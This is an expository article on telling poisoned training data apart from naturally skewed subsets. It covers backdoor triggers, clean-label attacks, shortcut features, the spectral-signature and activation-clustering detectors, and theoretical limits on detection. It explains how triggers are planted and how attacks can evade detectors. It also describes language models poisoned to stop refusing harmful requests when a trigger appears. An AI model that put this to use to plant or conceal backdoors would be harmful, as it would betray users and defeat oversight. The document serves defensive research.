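# Telling Poisoned Training Samples from Naturally Skewed Data Subsets with Training-Data Attribution

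## Poisoned samples, natural subsets and why they look alike

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Its best-known form is the backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training examples. The trained model works normally until an input contains the trigger, and then it returns the output the attacker chose. When a defender sees a model react to such a pattern, training-data attribution methods can help trace the reaction to its source. They score training examples by how much each contributes to a given model behavior.

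Clean data can produce the same reaction. If nearly all of one camera's photos show deer, a model may learn to treat the camera's mark as a sign of deer, and attribution will then lead back to a group of examples that nobody tampered with. Most research on telling the two cases apart concerns image classifiers, so the basic ideas are easiest to explain there.

### How a trigger gets into a classifier

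An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns from examples that people have labelled. For each example, the training procedure computes a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the example's label, and then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower it. As Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, examples the model gets wrong change the parameters more than examples it already gets right, which helps explain which poisons work. In a neural network, the image passes through many layers, and the vector of activations that a late layer produces is the image's learned representation. Several detection methods examine these vectors instead of the pixels.

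A model can learn any part of a picture that lowers the training loss, whether that part defines the class or merely accompanies it. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, formally describe how an attacker exploits this. The attacker picks a small random share of the training pairs (x, y) and replaces each with (T(x), d), where T adds the trigger and d is the label the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if the trained model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays about the same and the model gives triggered inputs the label d with probability close to 1. Because accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes, an ordinary accuracy test reveals little or nothing. In their account, the poisoned samples amount to an artificial subpopulation inside the data.

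The subpopulation can be small. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They used as few as 250 poisoned images, 5% of one class, and triggers as small as a single colored pixel. The models still scored 92–93% on the normal test set, the same as a model trained on clean data, and gave close to 90% of triggered test images the attacker's label.

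Those 250 images were dirty-label poison, meaning that they had the wrong labels, such as "bird" for a plane. A person who looks at the images will notice the errors. Turner and colleagues used a simple method to find some poisoned images of this kind. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used its loss to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled.

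Clean-label poison avoids that giveaway because its labels match its content. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, treats mislabelled and clean-label poison as the two main families of labelling strategy. Clean-label attacks are weaker. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed: even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% success. The model could already recognize the images from their content, so the trigger added little. They then made the poisoned images harder to recognize, either by blending them toward another class with a generative model or by adding small perturbations computed to confuse a classifier, so that the trigger became the easier cue.

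*Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that computes its trigger from a fixed formula, without training an auxiliary model. It reports that the attack consistently outperforms earlier clean-label attacks with a similar bound on changes to the image. So a defender can't assume that all triggers fail on correctly labelled images just because a plain corner patch does.

### The same behavior from honest data

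A shortcut is a feature the model relies on because it correlates with a label in the training data, though it does not define the class. A classic example is in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag in the corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that one high-scoring classifier relied mainly on this tag. Removing the tag sharply weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Anyone who didn't know the model's history would take this behavior for a backdoor.

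No one had planned it. The organizers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often bore a copyright mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organizers nor the contestants noticed for many years.

A shared feature does not always become a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep network on the same horse pictures, and removing the tag hardly changed its predictions. The network did use a different shortcut, recognizing aeroplanes partly by the padding that preprocessing added at the image borders. Preprocessing can also remove a cue. In ImageNet, photographs of cartons often carry Chinese-character watermarks, and some have a time stamp or domain name in the bottom-right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that a widely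 used network relied on the watermarks but probably not on the time stamps, since the usual preprocessing crops out that corner.

A shortcut may need very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to correctly labelled training images and found that one to three of them among 50,000 or more had a measurable effect. This result is not directly comparable with the weak clean-label attacks above, because the two studies measured success differently. Turner and colleagues counted an image only if its predicted label flipped to the target. Yang and colleagues counted it if the pattern raised the target's probability by more than a tenth, a much lower bar, and their strongest pattern was noise spread over the whole image. They also tested natural contexts, such as autumn scenery that appeared with only one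 kind of object. Ten such photographs, under 0.02% of the training set, significantly shifted predictions in five of nine trials.

A trigger can be seen as a shortcut that someone planted deliberately. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes triggers as features that an adversary adds to the input so that they correlate with a label. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) also treats triggers this way, but notes that the two subjects remain largely separate fields. Attackers can also use patterns that occur naturally. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call a trigger "semantic" when it already appears in some unmodified inputs, such as a car of a rare color or a certain combination of words. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto ImageNet cats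 without changing the labels, and the resulting model was biased toward predicting "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also point to triggers that exist without any tampering, such as a tennis ball in ImageNet.

### One time stamp, three histories

Suppose a wildlife classifier trains on 5,000 photographs labelled "deer" and 5,000 for each of nine other animals. 250 of the deer photographs have a camera time stamp where cropping will not remove it, and no photographs in the other classes have one. After training, someone notices that adding the stamp to a photograph of a horse tends to change the prediction to "deer". Here are three ways this could have happened.

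A volunteer fixed a trail camera beside a salt lick. The camera stamps every picture, and almost all the animals that visit the lick are deer. Its 250 photographs are correctly labeled and form a natural subset, a group of honestly collected examples that share a feature and mostly share a label. The model can recognize deer without the stamp, so it may ignore the stamp, as the deep network ignored the horse tag, but it may also rely on it.

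In the relabelling attack, someone stamps 250 photographs of horses, foxes and other animals and mislabels them as deer. The stamp is the only thing in those pictures that predicts the label, so training will strongly reinforce the model's reliance on it. Tran and colleagues found that in this setting the model classified about 90% of triggered images as the target class. Their test pairs included horses labelled as deer.

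In the stamped-deer attack, someone stamps 250 real photographs of deer and changes nothing else, so the labels are still correct. The model learns the same thing it would have learned from the trail camera. An attacker can strengthen the effect by distorting the deer to make them harder to recognize, but the distortion may itself be a clue to the poisoning.

Khaddaj and colleagues ran several attacks on CIFAR-10, and their results show the gap between dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Their models scored about 87% on clean test images. On images with the trigger, accuracy fell to 20% after one dirty-label attack with 1.5% poison, but only to 72% after a plain clean-label attack with 5% poison.

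### Three questions that are easy to run together

An investigator who finds the 250 stamped photographs could be asking three different things about them.

Attribution methods most directly address the question of which examples carry the behavior, but an example can carry the pattern without being poison. Khaddaj and colleagues define the support of a feature as all the training examples in which it appears. If the training set contained the relabelling attacker's 250 photographs and 20 genuine deer pictures with the same stamp, the support would include all 270. The 20 genuine pictures are benign look-alikes, which are harmless examples with the same pattern as the poison.

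The influence of a training example is the change in a chosen behavior when that example is removed or reweighted. The direct way to test whether the 250 photographs cause the network to label stamped horses as deer is to delete them, retrain from scratch, and see whether the stamp still has that effect. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and faster approximations don't always work. Yang and colleagues tried two approximate ways of deleting examples from a trained network, and neither was effective at removing the correlation. Even full retraining may not remove a behavior. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows a network trained without poison in which a small patch still acts as a trigger, changing about a fifth as many pixels as the planted trigger it is compared with. There may be no distinct group of training examples that causes such a patch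 to work.

*Did someone put them there on purpose?* This question concerns events outside the model. For the stamped deer, the first two questions have the same answers whether a trail camera or an attacker added the stamps. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the third can't be answered from the data alone without further assumptions. Evidence about it has to come at least partly from a provenance audit, which examines where training examples came from, who handled them and whether anyone changed them.

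The third question matters because the right response depends on the answer, even though the model misreads stamped horses either way. A defender removes poison and then investigates, because whoever planted 250 photographs may have planted others or may still have access. A natural subset should usually be kept. The trail camera may be the only source of pictures of deer at night, and deleting its pictures would make the model worse at recognizing them. The usual repair is to balance the data by adding stamped photographs of foxes and horses, so that the stamp no longer predicts the label. Yang and colleagues caution that such rebalancing usually requires knowing what the misleading feature is, which is hard when the feature is rare.

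Mistaking poisoned samples for a natural subset does harm, and so does the reverse. Balancing after the relabelling attack would leave 250 horses and foxes in the deer class. Screening out every suspicious group can disproportionately exclude legitimate observations from atypical subgroups, so Bi and colleagues want screening methods evaluated within benign subgroups. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program that inspected finished models for backdoors, raises the same concern. The program's researchers repeatedly encountered what they call natural trojans, weaknesses a model acquires from shortcuts such as cows that always stand on grass. False positives were a major issue throughout. Reese and colleagues also note that repairing a model nobody had poisoned needlessly lowers its accuracy.

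### How researchers score the methods

In the earlier relabelling attack, 250 of the 5,000 photographs labelled "deer" are poisoned. Suppose a detection method flags 300 of the 5,000, of which 240 are poisoned and 60 are clean. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, is 240 out of 300, or 80%. Its recall, the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, is 240 out of 250, or 96%. The 60 clean photographs it flags are false positives, and its false positive rate, the share of clean examples that are flagged, is 60 out of 4,750, or about 1.3%.

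When poison is rare, a method with a low false positive rate can still have low precision. If the same method searches all 50,000 photographs at the same rates, it still catches 240 poisoned samples but flags about 630 clean ones, and precision drops to about 28%. Real results vary just as much with the setting. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that its method flagged 470 of 471 poisoned samples and no clean ones in a run on chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10 with no poison, that method could flag 3% of the data, depending only on the random seed used in training.

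Many methods give every example a suspicion score and leave the cutoff to the user. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the ranking without requiring a cutoff. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two poisoned samples score 9 and 4, and three clean ones score 7, 3 and 1, the poisoned sample scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers report AUROC as a percentage.

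Attack success rate is the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class once the trigger is added. If the model labels 900 of 1,000 stamped photographs of other animals "deer", the rate is 90%. This measures the model's behavior, not the detector's performance. A shortcut learned from honest data also has a success rate, so the rate can't be used to tell where a shortcut came from.

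Precision, recall, false positive rate and AUROC all depend on a list of which examples someone planted. Suppose a method flags exactly the 250 stamped photographs. Its precision is 100% if the photographs came from the relabelling attack or the stamped-deer attack, and zero if they came from the trail camera.

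## What theory says the data alone can decide

The trail camera and the stamped-deer attack can produce the same 250 photographs with the same labels. That example is invented, but Khaddaj and colleagues use three cases from real image data to argue that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature.

In the hat experiment described earlier, pasting computer-rendered hats onto varying numbers of correctly labelled cats made hats a trigger for "cat". ImageNet's "tennis ball" pictures create a similar trigger without any tampering, since adding a small ball to a test image is enough to get that label. Models trained on CIFAR-10 likewise become more likely to answer "deer" when someone adds antlers to a picture from another class.

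The cases aren't equally convincing. A picture with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain a tennis ball, and antlers are part of a deer, so a person could reasonably say that these features belong to their classes and the hat doesn't. That judgment relies on knowledge of deer and tennis balls that isn't in the training file. The hats are also less convincing because a pasted hat can look pasted. Khaddaj and colleagues concede that their pictures are only somewhat realistic, and suggest that careful editing or an image generator would fix this. The hats show that a trigger can come close to a natural feature, and the other two cases show that a natural feature can have the same effect as a trigger. None of this is a proof, but the simplest form of the argument needs no experiments.

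### The argument in odds

A detector's answer depends only on the file it is given and any random numbers it uses. So if the trail camera and the attacker produce identical files, the detector is equally likely to flag either one. This is true whether it works on pixels, on learned representations or by retraining the model thousands of times.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, puts this in terms of odds:

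odds of attack after seeing the file = odds of attack before × P(file | attack) / P(file | honest collection)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If both histories were equally likely to produce the file, the ratio is 1. An investigator who put the odds of an attack at 1 to 99 before opening the file should then keep them there afterwards, even if attribution has picked out exactly the right 250 photographs.

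The ratio can still differ from 1 when both histories could have produced the file. If honest collections often contain a stamped batch of deer and attackers rarely make one, then finding such a batch counts against an attack. But the investigator needs information from outside the file to know how often each happens.

With a ratio of 1, the conclusion depends only on the starting odds of poisoning, and there is some reason to think they are low. In a post about language models on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a model already contains a near-infinite number of backdoor-like rules that nobody planted. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically much like a backdoor but harmless. If so, even an accurate test would flag mostly harmless cases, as with rare poison among many photographs. With 10,000 such rules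 and one planted trigger, a false positive rate of 1% means about 100 false alarms.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that defenders must know what the attacker wanted, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests, and look only for rules with that effect. This narrows the search, but in their experiments it wasn't enough to single out the planted trigger. They poisoned several models to stop refusing when they saw a planted trigger, then tried thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read, to see which ones set off the behavior. Many unplanted tokens worked too, and in one model the planted trigger ranked around the middle. Another method also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, so planted and unplanted triggers differed somewhat inside these models.

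They assume a defender without access to the training data, partly because they consider checking the data easy. For clean-label poison that looks optimistic.

### When the histories overlap only in part

Two histories will rarely produce exactly the same files, so the files usually give some evidence of which one occurred. Suppose the timestamps fit the light and season of the pictures in 90% of honest collections, but in only 30% of collections where an attacker made them up. A mismatch then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.7/0.1, or 7. If the odds were 1:99, they rise to 7:99, a probability of about 6.6%, so an attack is still unlikely. A match multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, and lowers them from 1:99 to 1:297.

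Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turn this into a bound. They measure overlap by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two histories give to any one set of files. It is 0 if the histories produce files with identical probabilities and 1 if they never produce the same file. When an attack and an honest collection are equally likely beforehand, every detector errs with probability at least

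½ − ½ × (total variation distance),

even with a full description of both distributions. If the match between stamp and picture is the only difference between the histories, the distance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the lowest possible error is 20%. Flagging every mismatch achieves it, since that rule misses 30% of attacks and flags 10% of honest collections.

Small differences can add up over many examples. Pichler and colleagues show that the distance between whole datasets is at most the expected number of poisoned samples times the distance between one poisoned example and one clean one. With 250 poisoned samples and a distance of 0.001 for each, no detector can get its error below 37.5%. With 2,500 poisoned samples at the same distance, the bound no longer sets a minimum error.

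Their main theorem concerns a detector that has to work against every attack. The detector knows the training data and the exact clean distribution, but not the attacker's distribution, and the two distributions must be almost disjoint. Even with these advantages, it can't guarantee better than a coin flip if the number of possible examples is infinite. If that number is finite, the required training set grows roughly as its square root. For images the size of CIFAR-10's and an error of 10%, at least 10^3697 training images are needed. Only very small tables of data avoid this problem.

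Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over an enormous set of possibilities, and an attacker draws from only a thousandth of that set. The two distributions barely overlap by the formal measure, but every poisoned example is also a legitimate clean one. A detector that doesn't know which thousandth the attacker uses can't tell the two apart until examples start to repeat.

The theorem covers distributions unlike any collection of photographs, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific scenarios. They rule out a detector that requires no knowledge of the attacker. In a toy example, they designed an attack to evade a detector that checks one summary statistic of the data. The attacker flips the labels of some samples and shifts those samples in a direction that does not change the statistic. With about half of 150 samples poisoned, the detector's test result was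 not significant.

### Four assumptions and how they fail

A defense therefore has to assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort the assumptions behind existing defenses into four kinds.

Many defenses, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, assume *separable representations*, meaning that poisoned and clean samples lie apart in the model's learned representations. This holds for a broad range of attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defense can design poison that mixes with the clean samples. The assumption can also mislead when there is no attacker. The trail camera's pictures are clean, but they share an angle, a background and a stamp, so they may well lie apart from the other deer pictures.

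Other defenses assume something about the shape of the trigger, for instance that it changes the pixels only a little. The hat violates that assumption because it is large, yet it still looks unremarkable on a cat.

A defender can also look at the effect on clean accuracy, assuming that poison doesn't help the model with clean examples. That assumption is sensible for a horse labelled "deer", but a stamped picture of a deer still teaches the model something about deer, so the test can miss clean-label poison.

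The last assumption, *well-supported natural features*, is that each feature needed for good predictions appears in more clean examples than the attacker can alter. A defender can then split the training set into many parts, train a model on each and take a vote. Each poisoned sample sits in one part and can change only one vote, so a large enough majority is guaranteed to be safe from any attack below a certain size. But many useful features are rare. If only the trail camera photographs deer at night, splitting its 250 pictures among hundreds of models leaves each model with almost none. In practice, the method can guarantee safety only against small numbers of poisoned samples while keeping competitive accuracy.

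Khaddaj and colleagues add the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Whatever a defense assumes about attacks, clean data may also fit that assumption, and researchers have been slow to check whether it does. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defenses are tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they flag clean ones.

### Spare capacity and the link between filtering and robustness

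In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) first ask when a backdoor attack can succeed. For example, a classifier might multiply three inputs by weights, add the results and answer "yes" if the total is positive. If the third input is always zero in the clean data, its weight doesn't affect predictions on that data. An attacker can then take some "no" examples, set their third input to 1 and label them "yes". A learner that fits all the data will give the third input a large positive weight, so setting that input to 1 will turn "no" into "yes".

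The free weight is an instance of what they call memorization capacity. This capacity is the largest number of separate regions outside the clean data that a class of models can label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct classifier on clean data with probability 1. For linear classifiers with d inputs whose clean data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, which gives 1 in the example above. If the clean data fill a solid convex region, linear classifiers have no free direction, so their capacity is zero.

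Manoj and Blum prove that the kind of attack they study is possible exactly when the capacity, counted only over regions that the attacker's patches can reach, is at least 1. The number of poisoned samples needed doesn't grow with the clean dataset, so the poisoned share of a large dataset can be close to zero. With enough spare dimensions, a random direction works as a trigger even if the attacker knows nothing about the data.

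The definition places triggers where clean data never occur, so in this theory every stamped trail-camera photograph is poison and no honest stamped subset can exist. In it, all poison is also mislabelled. The theorem explains why flexible models are vulnerable to triggers, but it can't help an investigator decide whether someone planted a trigger they have found.

The other half of the paper deals with defense. A learner that knows the family of patches an attacker might use, but not which one, can train on a robust loss, which counts an example as wrong if any patch in the family would make the classifier err on it. To keep this loss low, the classifier must answer "horse" for stamped horses because ordinary horses are labelled "horse", but it must also answer "deer" for the stamped horses labelled "deer". With enough such conflicts, no classifier can reach a low robust loss, and the learner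 can reject the dataset as corrupted. If the loss is low, the classifier resists the trigger. In trials on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poison.

Manoj and Blum show that two tasks are nearly equivalent. *Filtering* means removing enough poison that training on the remaining data gives a classifier that resists patches on new data. *Robust generalization* means obtaining such a classifier by any method. If poison makes up at most a third of the training set, a filter that meets this standard and keeps nearly all the clean examples can be turned into a robust learner. Conversely, if poison makes up at most a sixth, a learner that tolerates twice the actual share of poison can be turned into a filter. They attribute the factor of two to a limitation of their analysis.

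Both directions require plenty of clean data, a known patch family, and a finite VC dimension for the functions that compute the robust loss. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Manoj and Blum caution that such arguments don't explain how neural networks generalize, so the results don't automatically apply to deep learning.

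This test does not flag the stamped-deer attack, because a stamped deer labelled "deer" conflicts with nothing. But a model that reaches a low robust loss over stamps is unaffected by them, whether they came from a camera or an attacker. An investigator who knows about the stamp may therefore be able to repair the model without learning the stamp's source.

### Which evidence breaks the symmetry

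The basic argument applies to an investigator who has only a single data file. In practice, investigators often find wrong labels in the file, and many also have examples they trust or records of where the data came from.

**Label errors** distinguish some histories. The trail camera's photographs show deer and the relabelling attacker's show horses and foxes, so anyone who looks at the two files can tell them apart. But wrong labels can also be honest mistakes. If the volunteer copied a whole memory card into the "deer" folder without looking, the folder would hold 250 stamped photographs of whatever animals passed the camera, all labelled "deer", and could be identical to the relabelling attacker's file.

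It can even be unclear which labels are wrong. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies attackers who mislabel examples from one natural subgroup and use no trigger. It proves that if a learner makes its decisions subgroup by subgroup and trains on n examples drawn from k subgroups, at most n/k poisoned examples are enough to change what it returns with probability above one half. In one illustration, a subgroup had 20 genuine points and the attacker added 30. A defense that discards the examples with the highest loss then misidentified the genuine points as poisoned, because they had become the minority. The paper suggests a carefully annotated validation set as a remedy, but whoever builds it must know which subgroups an attacker might choose.

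Trusted samples can settle questions that the data alone cannot. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, consider a dataset that is half real and half fake, where the fake half has the same distribution as the real one except for a large shift. Without trusted samples, no method can determine which half is real, and the best it can do is return a short list of answers. A small verified sample can then pick out the correct one, and the number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

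The verified sample has to come from the same sources as the honest training data. In the wildlife data, 250 of 50,000 photographs (0.5%) are stamped. Suppose the investigator has 1,000 verified photographs from the same honest sources, and none has a stamp. If the stamped training photographs were honest, the probability of finding no stamps in the verified sample would be 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. If an attacker had added them all, that probability would be 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 150 in favor of an attack. With only 100 verified photographs, again with no stamps, it is about 1.7. If the verified photographs come from another park, where nobody expects this camera's stamp, the ratio is 1 regardless of how many there are.

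*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a trusted reference, though it looks like a direct rebuttal of the indistinguishability argument. It proves that a statistical test can detect any attack that works. The test uses one model trained on data known to be clean and another trained on the suspect data. For each input, it gets a set of plausible labels from each model using conformal prediction, which guarantees the sets' error rate. If the two sets share no label, it flags the input. When an attack works, the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned model rules out every other label, so the sets can't overlap. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the test's error rates were mostly slightly better than those of the best earlier method, and at most 1.2 percentage points worse.

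Esfandiari and colleagues object that attackers can learn to violate assumptions such as those Khaddaj and colleagues make. This is fair, but using a clean reference also requires an assumption, about the history of the data. Comparing models against that reference doesn't reveal intent either. If the trail camera's photographs arrive after the clean snapshot and the model learns the shortcut, the new model will classify stamped horses as deer and the old one won't. The test will flag those images because it detects a change in how the model treats the stamp. It can also flag images without such a change. With no poison in either training set, it still flagged 9.8% of the CIFAR-10 images that carried the trigger.

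Limiting the attacker can also break the symmetry. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a game in which the attacker alters a finished model and the defender judges whether a given input is the trigger. If the attacker could choose both the original and the altered model after seeing the trigger, they could win by starting from a model that already has an oddity at that input and moving the oddity elsewhere. The defender would see the same thing in either case and could only guess.

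Christiano and colleagues therefore draw the trigger at random after the attacker has committed to the original model. A defender with unlimited computing power can then predict the correct output from random samples, repeat this several times and take a majority vote. This succeeds with near certainty exactly when the backdoor changes a share of inputs much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Drawing the trigger at random is reasonable for an attacker who must make an arbitrary pattern work, but it doesn't describe one who looks through ImageNet, notices the tennis ball and uses it.

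Someone who controls training can hide a backdoor more easily than someone who only supplies data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored classifiers that no efficient procedure can distinguish from honestly trained ones. According to the paper, data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this sense, because spectral methods have worked well against it.

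Records of where each example came from add information that pixels and labels lack. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) compares two situations. In the first, all the data are merged into one set, and an attacker can alter a fixed share of it. Earlier work had shown that altering 5% can keep a learner's error at 10% or more, no matter how much data there is. In the second, the learner knows which source each example came from, and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources. The error can then approach the best possible as each source supplies more data, but this advantage is lost if the sources are merged before training.

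Their theorem assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. The trail camera violates that assumption because it is an honest source that resembles no other, so a method that flags unusual sources will flag it too. A column of contributors' names identifies people the investigator can ask, but moving the odds much requires a record that would differ between the two histories, such as the original memory card. If the pictures on the card already have the stamp, the camera made it. If they don't, the stamp was added later, which is inconsistent with the trail-camera explanation. If the attacker could also have rewritten the card, the likelihood ratio moves back toward 1.

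## Planted-poison experiments with learned representations

In 2018, two research groups proposed ways to search training data for poison without trusted examples or records of where the data came from. Both methods train a network on the suspect data and then examine its learned representations of that data, assuming that poisoned examples will be separate from clean ones in these representations. Researchers have since tested this assumption against many attacks, but much less often on unpoisoned subsets that are also separate from the rest of the data.

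### Spectral signatures

Training strongly reinforces a network's reliance on a dirty-label trigger, so Tran and colleagues expected the network to amplify the trigger's signal on the way to its late layers. They call the trace it leaves in the representations a *spectral signature*. Their method looks for it one class at a time:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. For each class, record the representation of every example and subtract the class average.
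3. Find the direction in which these centered vectors vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the vectors as its rows.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the class average along that direction, squared.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.
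6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about when the scores separate two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and suppose that neither the clean group nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The groups separate if

squared distance between the two means ≥ 6σ² / ε.

"Separate" here means that some cutoff has less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than the same share of the poison below it. Rarer poison has to lie farther from the clean data. With 5% poison, the squared distance between the means must be at least 6/0.05 = 120 times the variance bound, which puts them about 11 standard deviations apart. With 1% poison, the factor is 600, or about 24 standard deviations.

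The proof splits the variance in a class into the spread within the two groups and the gap between them. The spread contributes at most σ² in any direction. The gap adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between their means, which in the 5% case is 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ². Because this is larger than σ², the direction of greatest variance has to lie close to the line between the two means. If it lies exactly on that line and both groups have a variance of 1 along it, clean examples score about 1.3 on average and poisoned ones about 109.

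The lemma applies to any two groups of points, one small and one large, regardless of triggers, labels or intent. The trail camera's 250 photographs make up 5% of the deer class, so if the network places them 11 standard deviations from the other deer, the lemma applies to them as it does to poison, and the method will flag them. That distance depends on how much the network uses the stamp and the setting the photographs share.

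Removing the highest-scoring images also discards many clean ones. The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes to catch 250 poisoned ones. Its precision is therefore at most 6.7% across 3,750 removals. The method also removes the same number of images from a clean dataset. It can remove poison from a dataset, but the list of removed images is not evidence against whoever supplied them.

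Tran and colleagues' method worked well for cleaning CIFAR-10. They tested eight pairs of source and target classes, adding poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. The removal step caught every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the retrained network assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The gap between these two rates was under one percentage point in all 16 runs.

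The method did best against the strongest attacks. It caught all the poison in every main run where the attack success rate had exceeded 97%, while the 57 poisoned samples it missed came from an attack that had reached only 74%. This fits the explanation that a network that relies heavily on a trigger also represents it strongly. A naturally occurring shortcut that the network relies on heavily could stand out for the same reason.

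Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93% after retraining, even though thousands of clean images had been removed. Removing them had little effect because each CIFAR-10 class has thousands of others. Average accuracy over the whole test set would also barely change if the removed images included the only photographs of deer at night.

The learned representations were necessary. When Tran and colleagues ran the same computation on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Simpler measures also worked poorly. For example, the representation vectors of clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily in length.

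### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) split each class into two groups instead of ranking its members. They take the activations of the last hidden layer and reduce them to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of statistically independent signals. They then apply 2-means clustering, which starts with two centers, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

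This procedure always returns two clusters, even when a class contains no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either is suspicious. Chen and colleagues offer three ways to decide.

*Relative size* takes the least computation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 2-means put almost all the poison in its own cluster, while clean classes split more evenly, 70/30 at worst. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 15% of a class can therefore suspect any cluster below that size. The *silhouette score* compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. A high average means two clusters describe the class well, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of poison, though clean and poisoned classes sometimes scored close together. A compact cluster of 250 trail-camera photographs would look suspicious by either measure.

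*Exclusionary reclassification* performed best. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model on everything else and has it classify the removed examples. Let l be the number of removed examples that the new model assigns to their original label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other label. The score is l/p. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a cluster as poisoned if the score is below 1 and legitimate if it is above 1.

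The table applies this test to the 250 stamped photographs under four histories, including the one in which the volunteer copies a whole memory card into the "deer" folder by mistake. The counts are invented.

| History | New model's labels | Score | Verdict | Planted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling attack | 10 deer, 100 horse, 140 other animals | 0.1 | Poisoned | Yes |
| Memory card copied by mistake | 10 deer, 100 horse, 140 other animals | 0.1 | Poisoned | No |
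| Stamped-deer attack | 220 deer, 11 horse, 19 other animals | 20 | Legitimate | Yes |
| Trail camera | 220 deer, 11 horse, 19 other animals | 20 | Legitimate | No |

The score correctly separates wrong labels from right ones in all four rows, but it doesn't show who added the photographs. It flags the mislabeled photographs from both the attacker and the careless volunteer, and it flags neither the stamped-deer attacker's photographs nor the trail camera's. The score is still useful, because a defender would want to correct the memory-card mistake anyway.

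The test can also misjudge a cluster whose labels are correct. If the removed cluster holds the only deer photographed at night, the new model has not been trained on any such pictures and may classify most of them as foxes. A milder case occurred with clean handwritten digits when Chen and colleagues removed one cluster of fives and the new model recognized only 57% of them. The cluster still passed with a score of 9.4, which implies that the model assigned no more than about 6% of the images to any single wrong digit. If all the errors had gone to one digit, the score would have been about 1.3, close to the cutoff.

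In experiments on ten classes from three datasets, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean clusters at least 3.5. All the poison was dirty-label, the kind this test is suited to find.

The clustering itself was close to perfect on the same data:

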